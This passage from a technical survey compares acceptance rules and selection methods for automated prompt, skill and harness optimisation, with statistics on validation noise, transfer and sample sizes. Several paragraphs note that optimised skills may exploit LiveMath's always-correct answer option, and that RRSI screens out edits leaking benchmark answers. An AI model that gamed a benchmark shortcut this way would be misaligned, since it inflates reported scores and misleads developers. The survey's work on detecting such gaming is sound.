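At that level, a candidate with no losses needs five wins to pass, because the p-value is 0.031 for five wins and 0.063 for four. This is hard to achieve on a small validation set. SkillOpt's LiveMath split has 18 validation tasks, so five wins without a loss would raise the score by 28 percentage points. Once the incumbent solves 14 of the 18, no candidate can pass, because only four tasks are left to win.

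The cap can reject a candidate that passes the test. If the incumbent solves 10 of 18 tasks, and a candidate solves seven of the other eight but fails one that the incumbent solved, the p-value is 0.035. But the candidate fails 10% of the tasks the incumbent solved, so a 5% cap would reject it.

SAGE is equivalent to greedy acceptance when $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are all 1. With any stricter settings, it accepts a candidate only if greedy acceptance would also accept it. This holds only for a single decision, because once the two rules make different choices, their loops revise different skills, and the edits accepted in one run may not appear in the other.

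### PACE: a bet on each disagreement

A paired test needs a number of tasks fixed in advance. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a sequential test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of it on the candidate at each disagreement. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so after $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses the stake is

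$$E = 1.5^{\,w} \times 0.5^{\,\ell}.$$

The program skips tasks on which the two versions agree. It accepts the candidate when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, because the average multiplier is at most $\tfrac12(1.5) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 1$. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the probability were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would finish with more than the starting stake of 1 on average, which is impossible when no bet is better than fair. The limit holds however often the program checks the stake, even if it stops early.

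Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins. The table compares the number of wins that each rule requires, using a 5% level for the tests:

| Broken tasks | Greedy | Exact test, $\lambda=1$ | PACE | Exact test, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 18 |

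PACE's fixed bet also makes it likely to miss modest improvements. Over many disagreements, the stake grows only if

$$q\ln 1.5 + (1-q)\ln 0.5 > 0,$$

which requires the candidate to win more than 63% of them. Suppose a candidate changes the result on 20% of tasks and wins 60% of those. Its true gain is 4 points, but its stake tends to shrink, so a larger validation set would do little to help it pass. A smaller bet would make the test more sensitive to such gains.

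The 5% guarantee covers one candidate chosen before the test. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if the program first picks the best of several candidates on the same tasks, or reuses the tasks in later rounds. With four useless candidates and independent results, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is up to 19%. ZayxShawn also limits the guarantee to single decisions. A loop that tests 20 useless candidates may accept one on average.

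### A threshold based on earlier edits

A fixed 5% significance level requires the same evidence for every rewrite, even though the first rewrite of a poor prompt often helps and later ones mostly do harm. Hu and Tang's Bayes rule adjusts for this by combining an edit's measured gain with the gains of earlier edits.

Let the true gains of edits have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and let $e$ be the standard error of a measured gain $\hat\Delta$. If the errors are independent, the expected true gain is

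$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\left(\hat\Delta - \mu\right),$$

and it is positive when

$$\hat\Delta > -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

To estimate $\mu$ and $s$, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on hundreds of extra tasks in pilot runs. For the 1.5B model on TREC, the mean gain was 5.6 points for first rewrites (standard deviation 8.6) and −9.4 points for later rewrites (standard deviation 7.1). If the per-task variance of a measured gain is 0.1, the threshold for a later rewrite is 11.7 points with 16 validation tasks and 0.7 with 256. For a first rewrite on 16 tasks, it is −4.7 points, so the formula would accept a candidate that scored slightly below the incumbent. Hu and Tang added a rule that the measured gain must be positive, after an earlier version had accepted candidates with measured losses.

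On 16 tasks, a later rewrite needs a net gain of two tasks to pass this threshold and at least five to pass the exact test at the 5% level. The rule Hu and Tang ran also accounts for the error that candidates share from being compared with the same incumbent.

### Trials in which stricter rules did well

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that answered grade-school mathematics problems. The loop used 40 tasks for validation, and ZayxShawn measured the effect of each accepted edit on another 120. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so the proposer could make a large real gain by removing it.

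With the 1.5B model, greedy acceptance kept an average of 3.4 edits per run, and 33% of them lowered accuracy. PACE and an ordinary paired test each kept only the one good edit. All three rules raised accuracy by about 57 points, but PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance because it stopped early. With the 3B model, the average gain was 54 points for greedy acceptance and 74 for PACE and the paired test, but greedy runs varied so much that five runs per rule were too few to establish a difference.

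The decision was easy under a strict rule because the planted gain was large. When ZayxShawn planted a less harmful instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14, although 17% of the edits accepted by the greedy rule did harm.

Another experiment had no planted gain, and the models' answers varied at random between runs. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, while PACE kept fewer than one. Greedy acceptance lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by 4.9 points, and PACE left it unchanged. Greedy acceptance did not lower the 3B model's accuracy, although none of the accepted edits helped. Each rule had only three runs per model.

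ZayxShawn also tried a rule that controls the expected share of false acceptances over a series of tests. The rule accepted nothing in the runs without a planted gain. In the other experiment, it missed the large real improvement when set to a 1% level. PACE and the paired test had about the same average gain in that experiment, so the result supports strict testing but gives little reason to prefer a sequential test.

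SAGE's reported results are the most favourable. Wang and colleagues compared it with SkillOpt's greedy gate on four open models (DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6). SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 8.73 points. The average gain across models was 15.4 points on LiveMath, 12.8 on OfficeQA (questions about office documents), 6.8 on ALFWorld, 6.0 on SearchQA and 2.6 on spreadsheets.

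Accepted edits also broke a smaller share of previously solved tasks. With DeepSeek, the share fell from 36.5% to zero on LiveMath and from 42.8% to zero on OfficeQA. It was zero for every model on those two benchmarks and on spreadsheets. The rule selects directly against edits that break solved tasks, so a low rate on the validation set would be expected. A rate of zero could also mean that SAGE accepted hardly any edits. The paper does not report the number of accepted edits or the starting skills' scores, so the final scores do not show how much SAGE improved the skills and how much it only avoided damage done by the greedy gate.

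### Trials in which greedy acceptance did as well or better

Hu and Tang's pre-registered study compared four rules in whole runs. Each row of the table covers 32 runs, eight for each of four combinations of model and benchmark. The values of $\mu$ and $s$ in the Bayes rule came from the pilots, and the McNemar test used a 5% level. The last two columns show averages over the four combinations, in points.

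| Rule | Validation tasks | Edits accepted | Of these, harmful | Held-out gain | Final inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 16 | 69 | 19 | 7.2 | 17 |
| Bayes threshold | 16 | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 16 |
| Choose, then confirm | 16 | 31 | 5 | 5.6 | 13 |
| McNemar test | 16 | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Greedy | 64 | 111 | 34 | 9.3 | 8 |
| Bayes threshold | 64 | 82 | 25 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Choose, then confirm | 64 | 60 | 16 | 8.6 | 6 |
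| McNemar test | 64 | 28 | 5 | 7.7 | 4 |

No stricter rule beat greedy acceptance on average. With 16 tasks, the McNemar test accepted three edits in 32 runs, none of them harmful. Its reported final scores were the least inflated, but it missed most of the available improvement. On TREC, it gained 7.4 points less than greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points less with the 7B model.

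The evidence against the other two rules is weaker. With 16 validation tasks, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1. It was significantly worse only on GSM8K, where its values came from a single pilot run. Choosing and then confirming ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2. This rule splits the validation set in half, so each decision uses only eight tasks, and after the first round the confirmation half has already been used.

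A strict rule may have helped on GSM8K with 64 tasks. The McNemar loops gained 2.7 points and the greedy loops lost 1.1, but the difference was less than two standard errors. Hu and Tang's exploratory runs had also favoured the strict rule, but there were only three runs per rule.

An exploratory study ran whole loops with a similar test in place of PACE's published version. This test adjusts its bet to earlier results. With 16 validation tasks, it accepted nothing in six runs on TREC. With 64, the average gain was 16.0 points for the 1.5B model and 5.9 for the 7B model, compared with 17.8 and 15.4 under greedy acceptance. Each average comes from three runs.

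### Single decisions on fresh tasks

The same rules looked better when Hu and Tang tested them one decision at a time. They took candidates from earlier runs, drew a fresh set of validation tasks for each decision, and measured how each choice affected performance on other tasks.

With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. PACE raised it by 0.02 points, the McNemar test and the choose-then-confirm rule by 0.06 each, and the Bayes rule by 0.28. Perfect choices would have raised it by 1.40. With 128 tasks, all the rules raised accuracy by between 0.43 and 0.66 points, so the choice of rule mattered much less.

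The Bayes rule did better mainly because it accepted fewer edits. With 16 tasks, it accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. The share of accepted edits that did harm was almost the same under both rules, at 59% for the Bayes rule and 58% for greedy acceptance.

The Bayes rule also depends on a relevant pilot. When Hu and Tang took the pilot values from another model on the same benchmark, the rule still beat greedy acceptance by 0.88 points per decision with 16 tasks. When they took the values from another benchmark, it did no better than an ordinary 5% significance test.

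### Why the trials disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Wang and colleagues (SAGE) | ZayxShawn (PACE) | Hu and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the loop revised | Agent skills | Prompts | Prompts |
| Benchmarks | LiveMath, spreadsheets, SearchQA, OfficeQA, ALFWorld | Two sets of school mathematics and one of science questions | TREC, Banking77, GSM8K |
| Validation tasks | Not reported | 40 in the main runs | 16 or 64 |
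| Runs per setting | Not reported | 3 to 5 | 8 |
| How the rule was set | $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ tuned on held-out data | Fixed level and bet | Fixed 5% level, or values from pilot runs |
| Edits accepted by the strict rule | Not reported | 1 per run with a planted gain, under 1 without | 3 to 50 in 32 runs with 16 tasks |

Much of the McNemar test's shortfall on TREC probably comes from having too few tasks to detect real gains. In support of this, the shortfall with 64 tasks was 3.9 points for the 1.5B model and 6.2 for the 7B model, about half as large as with 16 tasks. SAGE should have faced the same difficulty if it used small validation sets with a strict significance level.

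However, most of SAGE's advantage came from a part of the rule that Hu and Tang did not test. Wang and colleagues also ran a version that compares skills task by task without the significance test. It beat SkillOpt's gate by 6.20 points on average, and including the test added another 2.53. Without a penalty above 1 or a cap on broken tasks, a task-by-task comparison makes the same decisions as greedy acceptance. The 6.20 points must therefore come from treating broken tasks more severely, from some other difference between the runs, or from chance. Hu and Tang's rules gave wins and losses equal weight.

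Chance alone is unlikely to explain why SAGE scored higher in all 20 settings, but tuning may have favoured it in every one. Its three parameters were chosen using held-out data, while the greedy gate has no parameters to tune. The two methods had the same number of proposed edits and used the same number of tokens, but the paper does not say whether those totals include the tuning runs. It also gives no results for untuned values.

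The benchmarks may have contributed too. SAGE's largest average gain was on LiveMath, where Ding and colleagues found an answer option that is always correct. An edit that exploits this shortcut can produce many wins and few losses, so it would pass a strict test more easily than a modest improvement in mathematical reasoning would. Nobody has audited SAGE's skills for the shortcut. SAGE's DeepSeek scores on LiveMath, 34.15% and 48.78%, equal 14 and 20 correct answers out of 41. One run on the 124 test questions in SkillOpt's split could not produce either score, so SAGE may also have used a different split.

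Hu and Tang suggest that lock-in may explain why stricter rules helped single decisions but not whole runs. If the incumbent's inflated score already makes it hard to replace, an extra threshold might mostly block good edits. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it directly by running the stricter rules in complete loops with fresh tasks each round.

Random variation between an agent's attempts could make strict acceptance rules more useful for agent skills than for the prompts in Hu and Tang's study, where the model's answers hardly varied. ZayxShawn's experiment with random variation gives some support for this, but it also removed the planted gain, so it doesn't show the effect of random variation alone.

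The starting prompt may also matter. Hu and Tang compared the rules only from one-sentence instructions, where rejecting a good first rewrite gives up a large improvement. They also started from a competent instruction on TREC, but ran only greedy acceptance from there. Only 5% of those rewrites helped, so a strict rule would have had many more harmful edits to block and fewer good ones to lose.

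## Trials of selection designed for transfer

A stricter acceptance rule requires stronger evidence that a candidate scores higher on the validation tasks. A candidate that exploits LiveMath's always-correct answer option would pass any such rule, because it does raise the score on those tasks. Some researchers have therefore changed which candidates the search favours by limiting the edits, choosing the validation tasks and metrics more carefully, or checking each edit against tasks other than the one that prompted it.

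### Shorter prompts with broader rules

Optimised prompts tend to grow, and the rules added late tend to cover fewer cases. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, combine the two tendencies in one quantity, the inefficiency of a prompt $p$:

$$I(p) = |p|\,\left(1-\bar{s}(p)\right).$$

Here $|p|$ is the length in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average share of inputs to which the prompt's rules are relevant. A 200-token prompt whose rules apply to 40% of inputs on average has an inefficiency of 120, and a 100-token prompt whose rules apply to 90% has an inefficiency of 10. For a counting task, "List each item before counting" is a broad rule and "count tomatoes as vegetables" is a narrow one.

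Nobody can calculate $\bar{s}$ directly, so TextReg relies on a language model's judgement. In each round, the model sorts the criticism of the current prompt into general rules, patches for particular cases, and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. It treats a rule that has come up in earlier rounds as more likely to be general. After each rewrite, the program compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, or the model judges that its rules have become narrower, the program asks for the next rewrite to compress or generalise it. Corrections that the task needs take priority over that request.

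All of this affects which prompts the optimiser writes. Fu and colleagues used the same validation check for every optimiser they compared, so they tested restrained editing rather than a new selection rule.

They optimised prompts on two kinds of logic puzzle with three objects, then tested them on puzzles with five and seven objects. The four small models in the test had played no part in the search. The comparison includes TextGrad, an optimiser that rewrites prompts in response to a model's criticism. The table averages the published results over the four models and four sets of harder puzzles, with four searches for each optimiser:

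| Prompt | Accuracy on harder puzzles |
|---|---|
| Fixed "think step by step" prompt | 53.3% |
| TextGrad | 53.2% |
| TextGrad with a penalty on length | 55.5% |
| TextGrad with slightly more optimiser calls than TextReg | 57.9% |
| TextReg | 60.2% |

TextReg leads ordinary TextGrad by 7 points, but the lead falls to 2.3 points when TextGrad can make as many calls as TextReg to the model that writes the revisions. The smaller figure is a fairer estimate of what restraint adds. A penalty on length alone produced a smaller gain. REVOLVE, another optimiser in the comparison, wrote even shorter prompts than TextReg, but they did worse on the harder puzzles.

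TextReg's prompts scored about 2 points below TextGrad's on new three-object puzzles but did better on the harder puzzles. An optimiser choosing between them by accuracy on three-object puzzles would therefore tend to pick TextGrad's. The 2-point difference could be chance, since there were 100 test puzzles of each kind, but removing TextReg's comparison of successive prompts moved the scores in the same directions. Accuracy on three-object puzzles rose from 88.8% to 90.1%, while accuracy on the harder puzzles fell for all four models.

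Fu and colleagues also tested prompts from different stages of the search on the seven-object puzzles, using two of the models. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 over 12 steps, while their accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy, slightly below the 48.6% they had reached halfway through.

A 41-token starting prompt might give an advantage to a method that favours short prompts. When Fu and colleagues started from two longer prompts instead, TextReg still had the highest average in seven of eight comparisons, though some of its leads were below half a point.

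### Limits on a harness's edits and costs

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) restricts both how harness edits are written and how they are chosen. A candidate may combine several changes early in the search but fewer later, which makes it easier to tell which change caused a gain. The proposer receives a record of every earlier candidate, with its score, its cost and whether the program accepted it. If progress stalls, the next candidate must include a change to something the search has not yet modified.

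Selection starts before scoring, when a second model reads the changes and rejects those that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. Rejecting them this early prevents later revisions from building on a candidate with an inflated score.

Candidates that pass this check must then meet a minimum score. Before the search begins, the program runs the unchanged harness several times to estimate the noise in its score, $\delta$. A candidate can't replace the incumbent if it scores more than $\delta$ below the best score so far, which stops the loop from accepting one small loss after another. If its gain over the incumbent, $\Delta S$, exceeds $\delta$, its relative increase in tokens, $\Delta C$, must satisfy

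$$\Delta C \leq \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S .$$

For example, if the limits were $\beta_0 = 5\%$ and $\beta_1 = 2\%$ per point, a harness that gained 4 points could use up to 13% more tokens. The program also lists components that have stopped producing gains, and the proposer can delete them.

In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a better harness on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The researchers then tested the harnesses on 40 more Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They also removed the two groups of rules separately:

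| Rules in force | Search tasks | Same-source test | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Neither group | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Proposal rules only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Selection rules only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Both groups | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The ranking of the four evolved harnesses on the search tasks is exactly reversed on the other benchmarks, so a developer who kept the top scorer on the search tasks would have chosen the one that transferred worst. The same-source test would hardly have helped the developer choose, because the four scores on it lie within half a point of one another and come from only 40 tasks. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers.

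Adding the selection rules improved the transfer score by 1.6 points without the proposal rules and by 2.6 points with them. This is the most direct evidence in these trials that changing the selection rule, with the proposer held fixed, can improve transfer. The researchers removed the benchmark check and the score and cost limits together, so the effect of each is unknown. The published tables give no error margins, so the order of harnesses separated by about a point is uncertain.

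Four earlier harness optimisers, run from the same starting point with the same number of candidates, averaged between 38.0 and 40.6 on the three other benchmarks. All four scored higher than RRSI on the search tasks.

RRSI's harness used 55% more tokens than the starting harness, and the experiment did not test the starting harness with equal compute, so some of RRSI's 3.9-point transfer gain may come from extra work on each task. Extra tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the harness evolved without either group of rules used far more tokens and gained only 0.6 points.

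In coding, a search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised the score there by 6.0 points and on SWE-bench Verified by 1.8. In engineering design, the score on Frontier-Eng, an unseen benchmark, rose by 4.3 points. Simulators grade Frontier-Eng, so the harness could not have gained by writing in a style that a judge model scores highly.

### A limit on how much an edit may break

*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the skill optimiser that had the best averages in the simulated market. A model first traces each failed attempt to the earliest step that departed from the skill, groups failures by cause, and identifies the part of the skill to repair. It sets aside failures that no edit is likely to fix because the agent lacks the ability.

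The proposer then writes four candidates from the same diagnosis. A cautious one changes only what the failures directly support, while a bolder one extends the repair to similar cases that have not come up yet. SkillBoost tries all four on the tasks that the current skill failed and runs the best two on the whole set. Let $F$ be the share of tasks that a candidate rescues and $B$ the share that it breaks. The program accepts the candidate with the largest gain among those for which

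$$F - B > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad B < \epsilon .$$

Like SAGE's cap on broken tasks, the second condition limits how many tasks a candidate can break. With a limit $\epsilon$ of 5% and a set of 100 tasks, a candidate that rescues 12 and breaks 8 fails the test, while one that rescues 3 and breaks none passes, although its net gain is smaller.

The published ablation does not isolate that condition. In the version without the gate, SkillBoost kept whichever candidate fixed the largest number of previously failed tasks. It never ran that candidate on tasks that had already passed, so any it broke went undetected. Restoring the full gate raised test accuracy in all six comparisons, by 3 to 13 points, but ordinary greedy acceptance might have done the same. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a longer rule fixed 20 cases and broke 23, so greedy acceptance would have rejected it too. Two of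 the scores with the gate also differ from the main results for the same model and benchmark, by 5.5 and 13.9 points.

Much of SkillBoost's gain seems to come from having more candidates. With Qwen-3.7-max on spreadsheet tasks, the final skill scored 61.1% when the proposer wrote one candidate per round and 77.9% when it wrote four, compared with 62.5% for the hand-written skill. Melcer and colleagues found a similar effect with prompts.

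Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, SkillBoost's test accuracy averaged 0.1 points below its training accuracy, compared with 7.8 points below for SkillOpt. However, a small gap between training and test scores does not show how well a skill will work when conditions change. On LiveMath, SkillBoost raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 28.6% to 76.0% with almost no gap, but nobody has checked its skills for the always-correct option.

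The transfer results are encouraging, but the hand-written skills used as the baseline vary in strength. Skills optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 beat hand-written skills in all eight tests on two other models, by 0.7 to 14.3 points. The largest gain was on BFCL-v4, a tool-use benchmark where the hand-written skill had done worse than no skill. Lin and colleagues did not test transfer for skills that their gate had rejected or that another acceptance rule had chosen.

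### Choosing the tasks and the metrics

Developers can also change the selection by changing the tasks in the validation set. In TransHarness, Xia and colleagues built a set of 100 source tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes. They favoured tasks that other models had rarely solved, but took at least four from each of 11 code repositories. None of those repositories appears in DeepSWE, the coding benchmark they used for one of their transfer tests.

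To measure how much the two sets differed, they labelled each task by its purpose, such as product features or developer tools, and calculated the total variation distance between the two mixes of purposes, which was 0.70. When they instead split DeepSWE in two at random, the distance averaged 0.13. At least by this measure, a held-out part of one benchmark is a much milder test than a new benchmark.

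Hard tasks supply many failures to learn from, but they can hide the damage an edit does, because the current prompt or skill solves few of them to begin with. A developer whose agent already succeeds on most of its work therefore needs to include enough tasks in the validation set that the agent can already solve.

A validation set can cover every group of tasks and still be too small to score each group reliably. Suppose a skill solves half of the tasks in each of 11 groups. If four validation tasks are drawn at random from each group, the skill's lowest group score will average about 13% by chance alone. An optimiser that picked the candidate with the highest worst-group score would therefore be choosing mostly by chance.

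A rule that no designated metric may fall has a similar problem. Suppose a candidate truly improves five metrics by 3 points each, and each measured change has an independent standard error of 4 points. The chance that any one metric does not appear to fall is 77%, but the chance that none of the five does is only 28%, so the rule would reject this candidate 72% of the time. The rule makes more sense if it covers only a few metrics that a developer can measure precisely, or if it allows small drops that could be noise.

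### Checking an edit against other tasks

TransHarness bases its edits on two recorded attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, rather than selecting edits by their validation scores. A model compares the attempts and writes a policy consisting of a place in the harness, a trigger, and guidance for the agent to read when the trigger fires. The guidance specifies what to check but not the correction, which depends on the task.

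A reviewer model then looks for advice that is too broad. One early policy was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The reviewer narrowed it so that the agent fixes failures caused by its own changes and reports the others.

Next, the program replays recorded attempts at other source tasks to find out where the trigger would have fired. Among $N$ pairs of attempts, let $n_-$ be the number in which it fires only in the failed attempt, $n_+$ the number in which it fires only in the successful one, and $n_\pm$ the number in which it fires in both. A policy passes if

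$$\frac{n_\pm}{N} < 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad n_- \geq n_+ .$$

With 20 pairs, a trigger that fired in both attempts for 18 of them would fail. These numbers exclude advice given at the start of every session.

Replay helps estimate how often an edit acts, but a recording can't show what the agent would have done after reading the advice, so TransHarness relies on a separate model to review the policy. This model is given the policy and the original pair but not the replay counts. It assesses whether the records support the diagnosis, whether the advice avoids giving away the source task's solution, and whether every correction depends on a failed check or an explicit requirement. The policy must pass on all three. In one search with the Qwen Code harness, 11 policies passed the replay test, and eight of them passed this review.

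The program never runs the agent with a candidate policy during selection, so no candidate can be chosen because of a lucky validation score. The drawback is that nobody measures whether a policy helps until the harness is complete.

Xia and colleagues compared four methods on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks. All used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same small starting harness and the same recorded attempts at the 100 source tasks. Self-Harness, one of the four, looks for recurring weaknesses in an agent's records and accepts changes after checking gains and losses on source tasks. The researchers ran each final harness three times, for 339 attempts. The counts of rescued and broken attempts follow from their published percentages:

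| Harness | Score | Rescued | Broken | Break rate divided by rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 73.2% | | | |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 43 | 57 | 0.49 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 45 | 44 | 0.36 |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 39 | 38 | 0.36 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 44 | 33 | 0.28 |

With a starting score of 73.2%, a harness raises the score only if the share of successes it breaks is less than 0.37 times the share of failures it rescues. The four harnesses rescued similar numbers of attempts, and their scores differed mostly because of how many they broke. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the source tasks but then lost 4.1 on DeepSWE.

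The comparison is weak evidence for ranking the methods. TransHarness gained 3.2 points over the starting harness, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 8.8, and its gains in the three runs were 6.2, 3.5 and zero. The amount of search also differed between methods. Meta-Harness tested only one candidate, so it had little chance to improve on its first attempt.

None of RRSI's four candidates, each tested on ten source tasks, passed its acceptance rule. Xia and colleagues therefore tested the rejected candidate with the highest success rate on the source tasks. It succeeded on 73.5% of 339 attempts, just one more success than the starting harness (73.2%), which a developer using RRSI would have kept, so rejecting the candidate made almost no difference in this case. Because the candidate was rejected, its result is weak evidence about harnesses that RRSI would accept.

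Results in other settings support the claim that TransHarness's edits transfer. Xia and colleagues tested TransHarness on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models, each in a small harness and in its own fuller harness. The score rose in all 12 combinations, by 1.1 to 7.9 points and by 3.5 on average. The combinations share tasks and models, so the 12 results are not independent, but a method with no benefit would be unlikely to raise all 12 scores.

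It is less clear which part of the method produced the improvement. No experiment removed only the replay test or only the final semantic review. A harness whose policies had not gone through the earlier reviewer scored 67.3% on DeepSWE, but it had 14 policies instead of the main harness's seven, and their content also differed. Two other experiments kept the policies' subjects but changed the timing or form of the advice. When the agent received the advice at the first opportunity instead of when the trigger fired, the score was 72.6%. When the advice prescribed a correction instead of asking the agent to check the evidence, the score fell to 65.5%. Both changes increased the number of broken attempts.

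Harnesses built from fewer source tasks sometimes did harm:

| Source tasks | DeepSWE score | Change from the starting harness | Broken, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69.9% | −3.2 points | 15.3% |
| 50 | 70.8% | −2.4 | 17.1% |
| 75 | 74.3% | +1.2 | 13.0% |
| 100 | 76.4% | +3.2 | 9.7% |

The harness from 50 tasks rescued slightly more attempts than the one from 100, but did worse overall because it broke more attempts that had been succeeding. More source tasks may better show where a policy will interfere with working behaviour. However, Xia and colleagues built the three smaller harnesses with different settings from the largest, so the settings could also explain the difference. The smaller harnesses had also gone through semantic screening, yet two of them did worse than the harness they started from.

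### Keeping one changed condition unseen

A developer who has tasks from a changed condition can add them to the selection score. In the invented run B from the start of the discussion, the kept skill scored 80 on validation and 57 on the robustness evaluation, while the rejected one scored 74 and 70. Averaging the two scores would give 68.5 and 72, so the program would keep the better skill. But the robustness evaluation could no longer serve as an independent test, because the score of 70 would have helped decide the choice and the winner's curse would apply to it as it does to any validation score. The skill's transfer score of 63 would still be a fair estimate, because the transfer evaluation played no part in the choice.

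The same thing happens without a formula if someone adjusts the method after seeing the results on the changed tasks. Fu and colleagues tried six values for the growth in length at which TextReg asks for compression, and average accuracy on the seven-object puzzles ranged from 54.6% to 57.1%. They used one value in all their main experiments, but a developer who picked the best of the six would need other puzzles to measure how well it worked. In RRSI, Xia and colleagues set the cost limits on the search tasks and kept them fixed for every transfer test, so those tests did not influence the limits.

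At least one changed condition should therefore be kept out of the search, and it should differ in kind from the conditions used in the search. If a program selects on paraphrased inputs and a second model, a new harness is a useful final test. New paraphrases would test only whether the result holds for more inputs of that kind. If the developer revises the skill because of a bad result on the reserved condition, that condition has become part of selection, and the revised skill needs a different one for its final test.

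Reserving a condition for testing keeps the tasks that most resemble future use out of selection, where they would be most useful. A developer with plenty of graded tasks from that setting can use some to choose a skill and the rest to estimate its performance there. The remaining tasks are then a same-source test, since they come from the same setting as those used for selection, and any further change in setting would need its own evaluation.

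## Measuring a selected variant after the search

A developer can still correct the score of a prompt or skill after a program has chosen it. That would fix the inflated score in the invented run A, but not the wrong choice in run B. The methods in this section mostly correct the score without changing the choice, but one of them, splitting the validation set, can make the choice slightly worse.

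### Scoring the starting and final versions on unused tasks

The simplest method is to run the starting and final versions on tasks that the search never used, then subtract the starting score from the final score. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the gain because these tasks did not influence the selection.

Hu and Tang tested this on their optimisation loops, including 151 with 16 validation tasks and 55 with 256. After 19 rounds, they compared several estimates of each loop's gain with the gain on 300 other held-out tasks. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and all errors are in points:

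| Estimate of the gain | Extra runs | Average error, 16 validation tasks | Typical error, 16 | Average error, 256 | Typical error, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the validation set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Validation gain, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| Gain on 16 unused tasks | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| Gain on 64 unused tasks | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
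| Gain on 128 unused tasks | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

Checking two versions on 64 tasks takes 128 runs, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 validation tasks uses to score candidates. For those loops, the check removed the average error in the estimated gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so a single check is still weak evidence of whether a particular loop made progress. With 256 validation tasks, the loop's own estimate of the gain was slightly too high but had a smaller typical error than the 64-task check.

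The shrunk estimate needs no extra runs. It multiplies each accepted candidate's lead over the other candidates by the reliability $h_w^2$, which the loop estimates from its own records. With greedy acceptance and 16 validation tasks, its average error still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across models and benchmarks. Shrinking the lead cannot correct an error that all candidates share, because such an error does not change the differences between them.

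Unused tasks also need to differ in content from those used in the search. Hu and Tang separated their tasks by identifier and later found 12 TREC questions whose exact text appeared in both the held-out set and the search pool. Removing them barely changed the results, but a few duplicates could matter in a smaller test set.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gain if the measured value is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain has to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. The standard error of a paired comparison is $\sqrt{v/n}$, so the number of tasks needed to detect a gain of $\Delta$ is

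$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,v}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,v}{\Delta^2}.$$

With a variance of 0.1 per task, a developer needs about 310 tasks to detect a gain of 5 points and about 870 to detect one of 3 points. The table covers the range of variances that Hu and Tang measured for single rewrites:

| True gain | $v = 0.03$ | $v = 0.1$ | $v = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 94 | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 260 | 870 | 1,700 |
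| 1 point | 2,400 | 7,800 | 16,000 |

A full search usually changes more answers than a single rewrite. After allowing for noise in the 300 reference tasks, the standard errors of Hu and Tang's checks imply a variance of about 0.17 in the per-task score difference between the starting and final versions. At that variance, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 530 tasks.

An agent whose results vary between attempts needs more tasks still.

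### When correcting the score costs more than it saves

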